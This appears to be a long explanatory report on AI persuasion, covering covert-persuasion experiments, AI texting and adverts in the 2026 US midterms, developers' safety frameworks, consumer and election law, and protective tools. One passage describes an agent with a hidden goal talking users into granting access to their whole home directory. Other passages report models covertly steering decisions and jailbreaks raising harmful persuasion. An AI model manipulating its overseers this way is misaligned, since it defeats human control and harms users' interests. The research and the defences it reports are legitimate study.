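Ethical tests can also overstate the danger. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Users of an unmodified version either saw no such arguments or had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

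| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, the effect among them was still only 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a real argument.

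This does not contradict the Reddit results, because posters on ChangeMyView had already chosen the subject and asked for opposing arguments. The AI accounts did not have to wait for the subject to come up. Covert persuasion may therefore be a greater threat in forums than in personal assistants. But even a one-point shift, if real, could decide a close referendum in which most voters used the same chatbot.

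The basic income study also shows that researchers can test hidden persuasion on people they have recruited, without intruding on an existing community. Sen and colleagues look for similar compromises in medical challenge trials, where doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, but only with informed consent, the lowest useful dose and precautions to protect third parties. A persuasion study could likewise ask participants to consent to unspecified deception, stick to low-stakes topics and explain everything afterwards. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) suggests running experiments on open platforms, where researchers can be more transparent and outsiders can scrutinise their work more easily.

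Some questions would remain, such as how well an AI posing as a human persuades people who suspect nothing. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis suggests one way to study them, by examining the traces of covert campaigns that others have already run. The moderators thought publishing the Zurich findings would reward the researchers and encourage imitators. Analysing the released comments carries less of that risk because the credit goes to people who didn't deceive anyone.

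## AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections

Most of the experiments described so far involved people who were paid to talk with a chatbot or had come to a forum to hear opposing arguments, but a political campaign has to approach voters who have done neither. The US midterms of 3 November 2026, the elections for Congress halfway through a presidential term, were the first national American elections after AI had outperformed professional canvassers in experiments. Campaigns used AI in text messages and adverts, and voters put their own questions to chatbots. There is no clear sign that this changed many votes, but most of the available evidence could not have revealed an effect of a plausible size.

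### Chatbots that text voters

The startup Convos sells campaigns an AI assistant that answers voters' questions about a candidate or cause, according to Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. It is an alternative to the typical campaign text, which co-founder Andrew Missey calls a "big block of information followed by a link". In the systems described by CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. In some cases it also tries to change their minds.

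One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. He was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local consent, but he saw the texts as another way to make people feel that someone was listening.

Few of the voters whom campaigns contact reply. Tadepalli cites one campaign's figures, in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. The response rate was even lower, about 0.9%, in a Wisconsin judicial election earlier in 2026, where the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people it identified as undecided and that over 10,000 had responded. Still, 10,000 conversations is about as many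 as each of the British canvassers who competed against AI had typically held in their whole career.

Both measures of engagement are hard to interpret. A reply may just be a request to stop texting. An hour is much longer than the conversations in the experiments, but people often put their phones down between texts, so an hour-long exchange may contain only a few messages.

### From replies to votes

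The laboratory results give a rough idea of what these replies are worth. If the texts have no effect on people who ignore them, then:

average shift per voter texted = share who reply × average shift among those who reply

Simon puts the average shift in the large British study at around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The table applies that figure to everyone who replied and then only to those who stayed engaged.

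| Who changes their view | Share of voters texted | Shift among them | Average shift per voter texted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies | 1.7% | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| The 20% of repliers who stay engaged | 0.34% | 10 points | 0.034 points |
| The 10% of repliers who stay engaged | 0.17% | 10 points | 0.017 points |

These are points of opinion, and most small changes of opinion don't change a vote. In the American election experiment, talking with the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who intended to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. If the effect were the same for everyone who replied to a text, the gain would be 0.017 × 2.1 = 0.036 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every 2,800 people texted. A campaign that texted 300,000 voters would gain about 107 votes. A little-known candidate might do better, since most Americans had already made up their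 minds about Harris and Trump. With an effect of 5 points, the same campaign would gain about 255 votes.

The real figures could easily be lower. Some people who reply to a campaign already support its candidate, so the campaign can't gain their votes. The texts also come from a campaign with an obvious interest in how people vote, while the instructions in the election experiment described the AI as neutral.

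Winning a few hundred votes can still be worthwhile if it costs little. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At an assumed 3 cents per text, 2,800 texts would cost $84, slightly above that range. AI makes the conversation very cheap, but a campaign still has to pay to contact thousands of people who never answer.

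### $187 million of adverts

Campaigns paid $187 million to promote AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is large because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. The $187 million figure comes from *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), a release from the Wesleyan Media Project, whose researchers track political advertising. The release also puts spending on all political advertising at more than $7 billion by late October, so the AI-generated adverts received less than 3% of the money.

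Most of the spending on AI-made adverts appears to have come late. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 adverts by 4 September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported the higher total on 21 October. Some of the increase may come from older adverts that researchers had previously missed.

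The Wesleyan list includes any advert that AI tools "generated or enhanced", which could cover both a wholly AI-generated video and an ordinary one with an AI-generated background. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for an advert that was clearly the first kind, a 40-second clip of his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) calls it obviously fabricated, so it probably deceived few people. Other fabrications may be harder to spot, and Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no label disclosing the AI material.

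An advert made with AI doesn't test a model's skill in conversation, because a person may have written the script and viewers can't raise an objection and get an answer. AI outperformed champion debaters because it could write more in the time available, which doesn't help in a 40-second film. The $187 million is what campaigns spent to promote the adverts, and a bad advert costs as much to broadcast as a good one. To find out whether AI makes adverts more persuasive, researchers would have to produce the same script with actors and with AI, then show the two versions to randomly chosen voters.

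### Asking a chatbot about the ballot

Some voters turned to chatbots on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Hain who had no time for the usual research and used a chatbot instead. He liked the result enough to recommend the method on TikTok. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), an analyst named Haines says voters used to ask campaign workers at the door about viral posts, and now they bring up what ChatGPT told them.

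Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. 44% said they would use it to summarise news or political topics, and 43% to check facts. Someone who uses a chatbot to check facts is unlikely to check its answer against anything else, so its mistakes matter more.

Chatbots made mistakes, including about how to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. It judged that 12% of answers, made up of the 6% that were inaccurate and the 6% that were outdated, could meaningfully mislead people and affect their ability to vote. Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late, which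 could cause someone to miss the vote even though it wouldn't change their opinion.

Forum AI found many more errors in a study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. At least 54% must therefore have failed solely on bias or sources, where judgements are more open to dispute. The two studies asked different questions and used different standards, so the gap between 6% and 36% does not mean that one of them is wrong.

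Neither study shows whether chatbots pushed voters towards one party. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who are studying chatbots' election answers, told the *New York Times* that it was too early for definite conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they were still working out how to analyse their data. If answers vary by user, an audit that sends standard questions from a few accounts may miss what many voters see. Haines found that asking the same question in another language also changed the answer and the sources it drew on.

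According to WTOP, chatbots are more likely to cite local news articles than national ones, and they rarely use some sources that rank high in a Google search. A campaign that knew which articles chatbots rely on could try to influence the chatbots' answers without contacting voters.

### Is superhuman persuasion missing from the world?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. In an essay published two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli accepts that AI has shown superhuman persuasion in studies but argues that the skill does not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if it did, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. Tadepalli looks for such effects in the midterms, in covert influence operations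 and on social media, and finds none.

The first evidence is the AI adverts. Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending on them to Republicans, who then did badly in the election. Deck gives the same percentage for the share of the adverts that came from Republican-affiliated groups. But a party can lose for many reasons, and these adverts were a small part of the Republican campaign. Republicans were also outspent on advertising in some important races. In the last two full weeks of October, 93% of advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's went to adverts favouring the Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Tadepalli also cites the campaigns' own admission that the AI adverts weren't very effective, which is better evidence but concerns adverts and not conversation.

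The text messages are more relevant because they involve the kind of conversation in which AI did best in experiments. The 1.7% response rate is strong evidence that campaigns struggle to start such conversations, but it does not measure how much the people who replied changed their minds. Campaigns also used the texts to learn what voters cared about, so persuasion was only part of the purpose.

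Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it relies on polls. Tadepalli reasons that successful AI messages would have caused a late swing towards Republicans, who sent most of them, and that polls would have partly missed this swing. Republicans should therefore have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as who agrees to answer them and who turns out to vote. Perhaps the error would have been slightly larger without the AI adverts. Any voters whom AI persuaded in September would have told pollsters their new preference in October, so the polls would already have included them. A four-point polling error would also hide even a large gain from AI, such as doubling an advert's effect on the people who saw it from half a point to a whole point.

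Someone could use the same reasoning, just as unconvincingly, to argue that the texts worked. Parsi is a Democrat, and Defend Our Courts supported judges aligned with the Democrats. If Democrats did most of the AI texting, their four-point gain over the polls could be attributed to the texts. But a gain of 0.036 points among the people texted is about a hundredth of the polling error.

### Covert accounts

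Tadepalli's evidence on covert influence operations comes from OpenAI's first report on the subject, published in 2024. The report described five operations that had used OpenAI's models, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. The scale measures how far an operation spreads, from a single community on one platform to a response from policymakers or a call for violence. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting no replies from other people.

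The report is good evidence that fluent text did not win these operators an audience in 2024, but it is too old to show what 2026 models can do. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and a careful operator could escape its notice by running an open model on its own machines. The Breakout Scale measures reach, so a low score does not show that the few people who read the posts found them unconvincing.

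The Midas Project uncovered a more recent example, a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls so that Nvidia could sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that such posts have changed anyone's mind and asks whether readers ever see effective AI persuasion online. What readers notice is a poor test, because people rarely recognise persuasion that works on them, and clumsy networks are much easier to find than good ones. The Zurich researchers reported that ChangeMyView users never said they suspected AI had written the comments, some of which earned deltas.

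### Attention and trust

Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is more convincing than the evidence from the election results. People in experiments have agreed to pay attention, the AI can write long and coherent paragraphs, and participants tend to trust it by default. Simon makes the same point about attention and expects the difficulty of getting it to limit AI's helpful influence as well as its harmful influence. A chatbot that could talk people out of a conspiracy theory or help them quit smoking can only do so if they start the conversation.

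Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less certain, because many take part for the money, and in the British experiments the people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start changed their views more than average.

Linch also trusts real-world evidence more than laboratory results, but notes that experiments may understate what models can do because practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from getting the most out of the models.

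These views are compatible with the experiments. A model can be better than a professional at persuading people who listen and still change few votes, because hardly anyone listens. Tadepalli goes further, concluding that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. The midterms provide good evidence about how many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot, but almost none about how those conversations affect them.

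### Effects too small to see in an election

Small effects could still matter in a close race. If a campaign texted the same voters five times and a new 1.7% replied each time, about 8% would reply at least once. The actual figure would be lower, because the same people would probably reply again and others would block the number. Whether several conversations persuade a person more than one does is unknown.

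Everyday chatbot use could matter more, because it does not depend on voters responding to a campaign. If a fifth of voters asked a chatbot about a race and its answers moved their votes by an average of one percentage point towards one candidate, that candidate would gain 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points, more than five times the estimated gain from texting. In a Senate race with three million votes, that would be 6,000 votes. The assumed one-point shift is the same size as the statistically insignificant shift in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The gain would not show up as a late swing or a polling error, because people would have been asking chatbots for months. This calculation assumes that the answers lean the same way, but different chatbots may cancel each other out.

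Election results cannot show whether the texts changed votes, but a campaign could test this with an experiment. When someone replies to a text, the campaign could randomly assign that person to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only asks about local concerns. The expected difference between the groups would be about 2 percentage points, and about 9,000 people in each group would be enough to detect it reliably. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that would take about a million texts, slightly fewer than Defend Our Courts sent in Wisconsin, plus a follow-up survey that most of the repliers would have to answer. Comparing all voters who got the texts with voters who didn't would be impractical, because the expected gain would be only 0.036 percentage points. Detecting it reliably would take about 30 million people in each group, even if researchers knew how every one of them had voted.

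## Rules and safeguards for deployed models

Political campaigns and shops that use chatbots to text voters or sell products usually rent a model from a company that has already decided what the model may do. That company can test how persuasive the model is before releasing it, forbid some uses and train it to refuse others. Laws on manipulation and false advertising also apply, and researchers have begun to test tools that protect users directly. Most of these measures don't stop an ordinary sales pitch that contains one invented fact.

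### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and the ability to act autonomously. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards. The company rated o1, which played the con artist in MakeMePay, "medium" for persuasion.

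In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
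- The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but does not explain which ones it fails. The most obvious is severity, since someone could swing an election without killing anyone. It is less clear whether persuasion fails the criteria of novelty and irreversibility. People manipulated voters long before AI, but OpenAI also counts a harm as new if it was previously impossible at the same scale or cost, and millions of individual conversations might qualify. An election result is also hard to reverse.

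OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of AI content. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may stop some harmful uses, but a high score on a persuasion test can no longer block a release under the framework.

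Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. El and Zou needed only an hour or two of fine-tuning to make a small model more persuasive, so a test of the original model can quickly go out of date. But the framework no longer listed persuasion, so tests of fine-tuned models would probably not have measured it.

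Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents a year later because of legal requirements. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but sets none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

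That argument has some merit, since the harm from an influence operation depends partly on how many people it reaches, which can be seen only after release. But monitoring works best when misuse is easy to recognize. A network of fake accounts might stand out in OpenAI's records, while a shop whose AI sales assistant exaggerates slightly in every conversation would look like a normal customer.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

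Google DeepMind made the opposite change in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's, adding harmful manipulation to the risks that can hold up a release. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. A model that reaches an earlier alert threshold gets a closer assessment. If a model reaches the Critical Capability Level, Google must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to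 the public.

A model that reaches the threshold could therefore still be released. Google can also consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The framework also recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

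No Gemini model is known to have reached the manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief compared with static material that involved no AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of people changed their belief after reading the static material, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking with the model. This large effect did not reach even the lower alert threshold. The card doesn't give that threshold's value, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came.

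The figure also depends on how convincing the static material was, as the supplement cards in Google's experiments showed. Because Google bases the threshold on outcome harms, a model that often used guilt and fear but changed few minds could stay below it indefinitely.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes manipulation among the dual-use capabilities that the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and weapons.

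### Anthropic and the rules on elections

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of these frameworks, mainly covers weapons and automated AI research and has no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic addresses persuasion through rules of conduct instead. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. This rule is close to El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but it allows more appeals to emotion.

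The companies' rules for customers differ most on elections. OpenAI broadly restricts political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic used to ban campaign material broadly, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. Google prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes if the claims are meant to deceive. An honest speech for a candidate could therefore break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's or Google's.

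Written rules do not necessarily change what a model does. In the Yale experiments, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI never refused to argue for their assigned political positions. OpenAI did enforce its rules when it blocked El and Zou's election fine-tuning job.

### When the model persuades its overseer

Persuasion also affects how well people can control AI. Companies increasingly give models tasks that involve running code, moving files and spending money, and have a person approve the risky steps. A model that can persuade that person to approve a step can take it without bypassing any technical safeguards.

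*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 participants across four tasks. In one, people discussed a website's setup with a coding agent whose hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in their home directory, where people usually keep their personal files. In the others, an adviser with a hidden goal tried to influence a hiring decision, an investment or a business pitch. Across the four tasks, participants made the decision the model was steering them toward 65.4% of the time.

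OpenAI's framework still covers some of this in its research categories, which the company studies but does not treat as full release criteria. These include models that deceive people to undermine safeguards and models that carry out long attacks involving "successful social engineering". OpenAI can therefore drop persuasion of the public from its tracked risks and still study whether a model could trick its supervisors. But both may rely on much the same skill, so a company that stops measuring persuasion of the public may miss an early warning that a model could trick its supervisors.

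### What the law makes of an invented silicone case

Whether a shop could legally publish the watch-case pitch in which El and Zou's model made up a claim about silicone depends on which law applies.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its ban on manipulation applies only if all of these are true:

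1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The silicone pitch might meet the first three conditions. A false detail can be deceptive, and a shopper who wanted silicone may buy the case because of it. "Purposefully" is open to dispute, because the shop only trained the model to sell and told it to stay truthful. The pitch almost certainly fails the fourth, since the buyer usually loses only the price of a watch case. A buyer who chose silicone because of a serious allergy to other materials would have a better argument. Under the Act's introductory text, the harm need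 not be intended, but ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation of this kind.

An older EU law, the directive on unfair commercial practices, fits the case much better. It prohibits false information about a product's main characteristics, including its composition, if that information is likely to affect the average consumer's decision to buy. The prohibition applies whether a person or a model wrote the text.

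The American rule is similar. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. Intent is not part of the test. The pitch explicitly states what the product is made of, and the FTC would normally presume such a claim to be material.

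Proving that the case really was silicone might not protect the shop, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and a model's guess is not one. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a single watch case, but it might act against a shop whose model invented details about thousands of products.

Both laws do little to restrict vaguer pitches. "High-quality materials" is probably puffery, praise so general that the law assumes nobody relies on it. The line about careful owners makes no factual claim that could be disproved, so it would have to be challenged as unfair. The FTC's test for unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The shopping assistant that warned readers only about unsponsored books would face more legal risk, because hiding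 a payment for a recommendation can be a deceptive omission. With a clear sponsorship label, the same one-sided warnings might be legal, although labels did little to reduce their effect.

If the model invented a figure in a campaign speech instead, Section 5 would generally not apply, because it covers commerce, not a candidate's political claims. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry a label, the sponsor's name and information about the money spent, but does not require their claims to be true. It also restricts the use of personal data to target adverts online and bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity.

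The restrictions on targeting protect privacy, but a campaign could follow them and lose little persuasive power, because personalisation added very little to persuasion in the large British study. The regulation also probably does not cover an independent chatbot that gives a slanted answer to a voter's question, since nobody has paid for that answer as an advert.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the largest models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks they must assess. The research nonprofit METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on the code, in which a developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, states the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models may reach the next one. OpenAI's framework has no such tiers, safeguards or estimates for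 manipulation.

The code would not apply to the silicone pitch. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Llama-3.1-8B, which El and Zou trained to sell, took less than a tenth of that. This limit makes less sense for persuasion than for weapons, where the largest models are the most dangerous, because a small Llama model was persuasive in the British study.

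### Whether models refuse

A model can also protect people by refusing to help with unethical persuasion, but two tests from 2025 found that many models did not refuse. One of these tests, PersuSafety, introduced in *LLM Can Be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), gave eight widely used models persuasion tasks with six kinds of unethical aim and checked their messages for 15 unethical strategies. Most of the models failed to recognise harmful tasks consistently and used unethical strategies in their conversations.

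*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade. The model talks with a simulated user about subjects that range from ordinary disputes to conspiracy theories and serious crimes, and a judging model decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Because the eval doesn't measure whether the attempt succeeds, the simulated user doesn't have to react like a person. Many leading models argued for harmful positions, and they did so more often when given jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training).

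In the same group's 2026 test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused almost every extreme request, which shows that developers can train models to refuse such requests. But Google's models had become worse at refusing them.

Refusals depend on the request looking harmful, but a request for a campaign speech does not look harmful, and neither does "Write a sales pitch that stays true to the description." In Google's experiments, Gemini also sometimes manipulated people without being told to. A model that refused every request to persuade would avoid this problem, but it would be useless to a charity or a doctor who wants patients to take their medicine.

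### A second model that warns the user

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a protection that works even when the persuading model cooperates fully with a dishonest owner. A second model, called the warden, reads the conversation as it happens. After each turn, it either stays silent or sends the user a private note warning that the other model may be manipulating them and suggesting how to respond. The warden can't block messages or read the other model's hidden reasoning, and the user can ignore its notes.

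Each participant completed all four tasks, two with an honest model and two with a manipulative one (Gemini 3 Flash), so they could not assume that every adviser was manipulative. Half of the participants also had a warden, the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a warden, the manipulative model's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%.

| Task | What the manipulative model wanted | Fall in its success rate |
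|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy with a probably lower payoff | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

The warden also interfered with honest advice, reducing the share of people who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a fair discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest interest in the best average return as suspicious.

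Whether an always-on warden helps overall depends on how often people meet a manipulative model. If a share *p* of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents 35.0 × *p* bad decisions per 100 conversations and causes 8.6 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If fewer than about one in five conversations are manipulative, the warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevents.

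This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it underrates the warden. Some false alarms did little harm. In the file task, for example, cautious users typically offered the honest agent the specific files it needed instead of the whole folder. A bad investment or a stolen file may also do far more harm than an unnecessary doubt. Still, the result suggests using a warden mainly for risky decisions, such as those involving money or computer access.

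In 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much weaker than the manipulator lowered the rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for the oversight of future models, because people will need to use systems they already trust to check more capable ones. But neither result shows whether wardens would still work if the manipulator knew about them and adapted its messages to avoid detection.

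A warden would also miss some of the harms in the earlier experiments. Without the product description, it could not detect from the sales conversation that the silicone was invented. It would have similar trouble detecting when a chatbot had selected true facts to favour one side.

### A lesson in how models learn

Another approach prepares people before they meet a persuasive model. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, an interactive lesson in which the user plays a language model in training. The user predicts the next word, imitates example answers and then picks the replies that earn the highest reward. The lesson also explains how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to use emotional appeals.

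In the experiment, 274 Americans either took the lesson or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that made an appeal for Save the Children, asked for money without a specific cause (a version of MakeMePay), or promoted certain hotels as "Featured" during a hotel booking.

People who took the lesson had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. For example, if half of the control group was persuaded, about 37% of those who took the lesson would be. The estimate is imprecise, because the data are compatible with reductions in the odds from 4% to 65%.

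The average also includes the charity appeal, where being persuaded is not obviously a bad outcome. In all three situations, a smaller share of people gave money after the lesson. Fan and colleagues point out that those who paid gave more on average to the charity after the lesson ($72, compared with $63) and less to the con artist ($43, compared with $61), which suggests that they had become more discriminating. But these averages cover only the people who paid, and the lesson may have changed which people paid. The sums are large for people earning $12 an hour, so the money was presumably not their own.

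In the hotel task, people who had taken the lesson spent about a third longer with the chatbot than the control group did. They also rated it as more truthful and socially responsible, even though it was promoting featured hotels. Knowing how a model works may therefore make people more careful in general without helping them notice a hidden commercial interest. Everyone used the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show whether the caution lasts.

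### Pointing out the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) describes a chat interface that shows people how a model is manipulating them. The interface, DISARM, names the tactic in a reply, highlights the relevant words and explains what hidden incentive the tactic might serve. It also keeps a summary of the tactics used so far. In an early version, a panel beside the chat listed all 17 tactics in detail, including flattery and false scarcity. Twelve people tried it and mostly ignored the panel because there was too much to read, so the researchers replaced it with something simpler.

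In a test of DISARM, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. Those who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the model's position than those who had the same kind of chat without it. They also rated the model as less ethical and less reliable, and many argued back.

That effect is much larger than the effect of the sponsorship labels in the book experiment. The labels disclose that someone has paid, while DISARM shows shoppers which sentence is influencing them and why, as they read it. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that specific warnings work better than general ones.

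The advising model in the main experiment was always manipulative, so the 78% doesn't measure false alarms. An interface that cast doubt on every adviser would have passed the same test, and the warden's mistakes with honest models show that false alarms are a real problem. The researchers also wrote the manipulative model and knew its goals, but a tool like DISARM on someone's phone would have to infer a model's goals from the conversation.

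DISARM also focuses on emotional manipulation, while the most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments mainly supplied facts, some of them false. A calm, well-organised paragraph with a wrong number in it may contain no tactic to highlight, so a fact-checker would be more useful there.

These tools help only if people have them when they need them. A shop gains nothing by adding a warden to its own sales assistant, so the tool would have to come from someone else, perhaps the maker of the browser or phone. That company would then be reading its customers' private conversations, and it might have its own products to sell.
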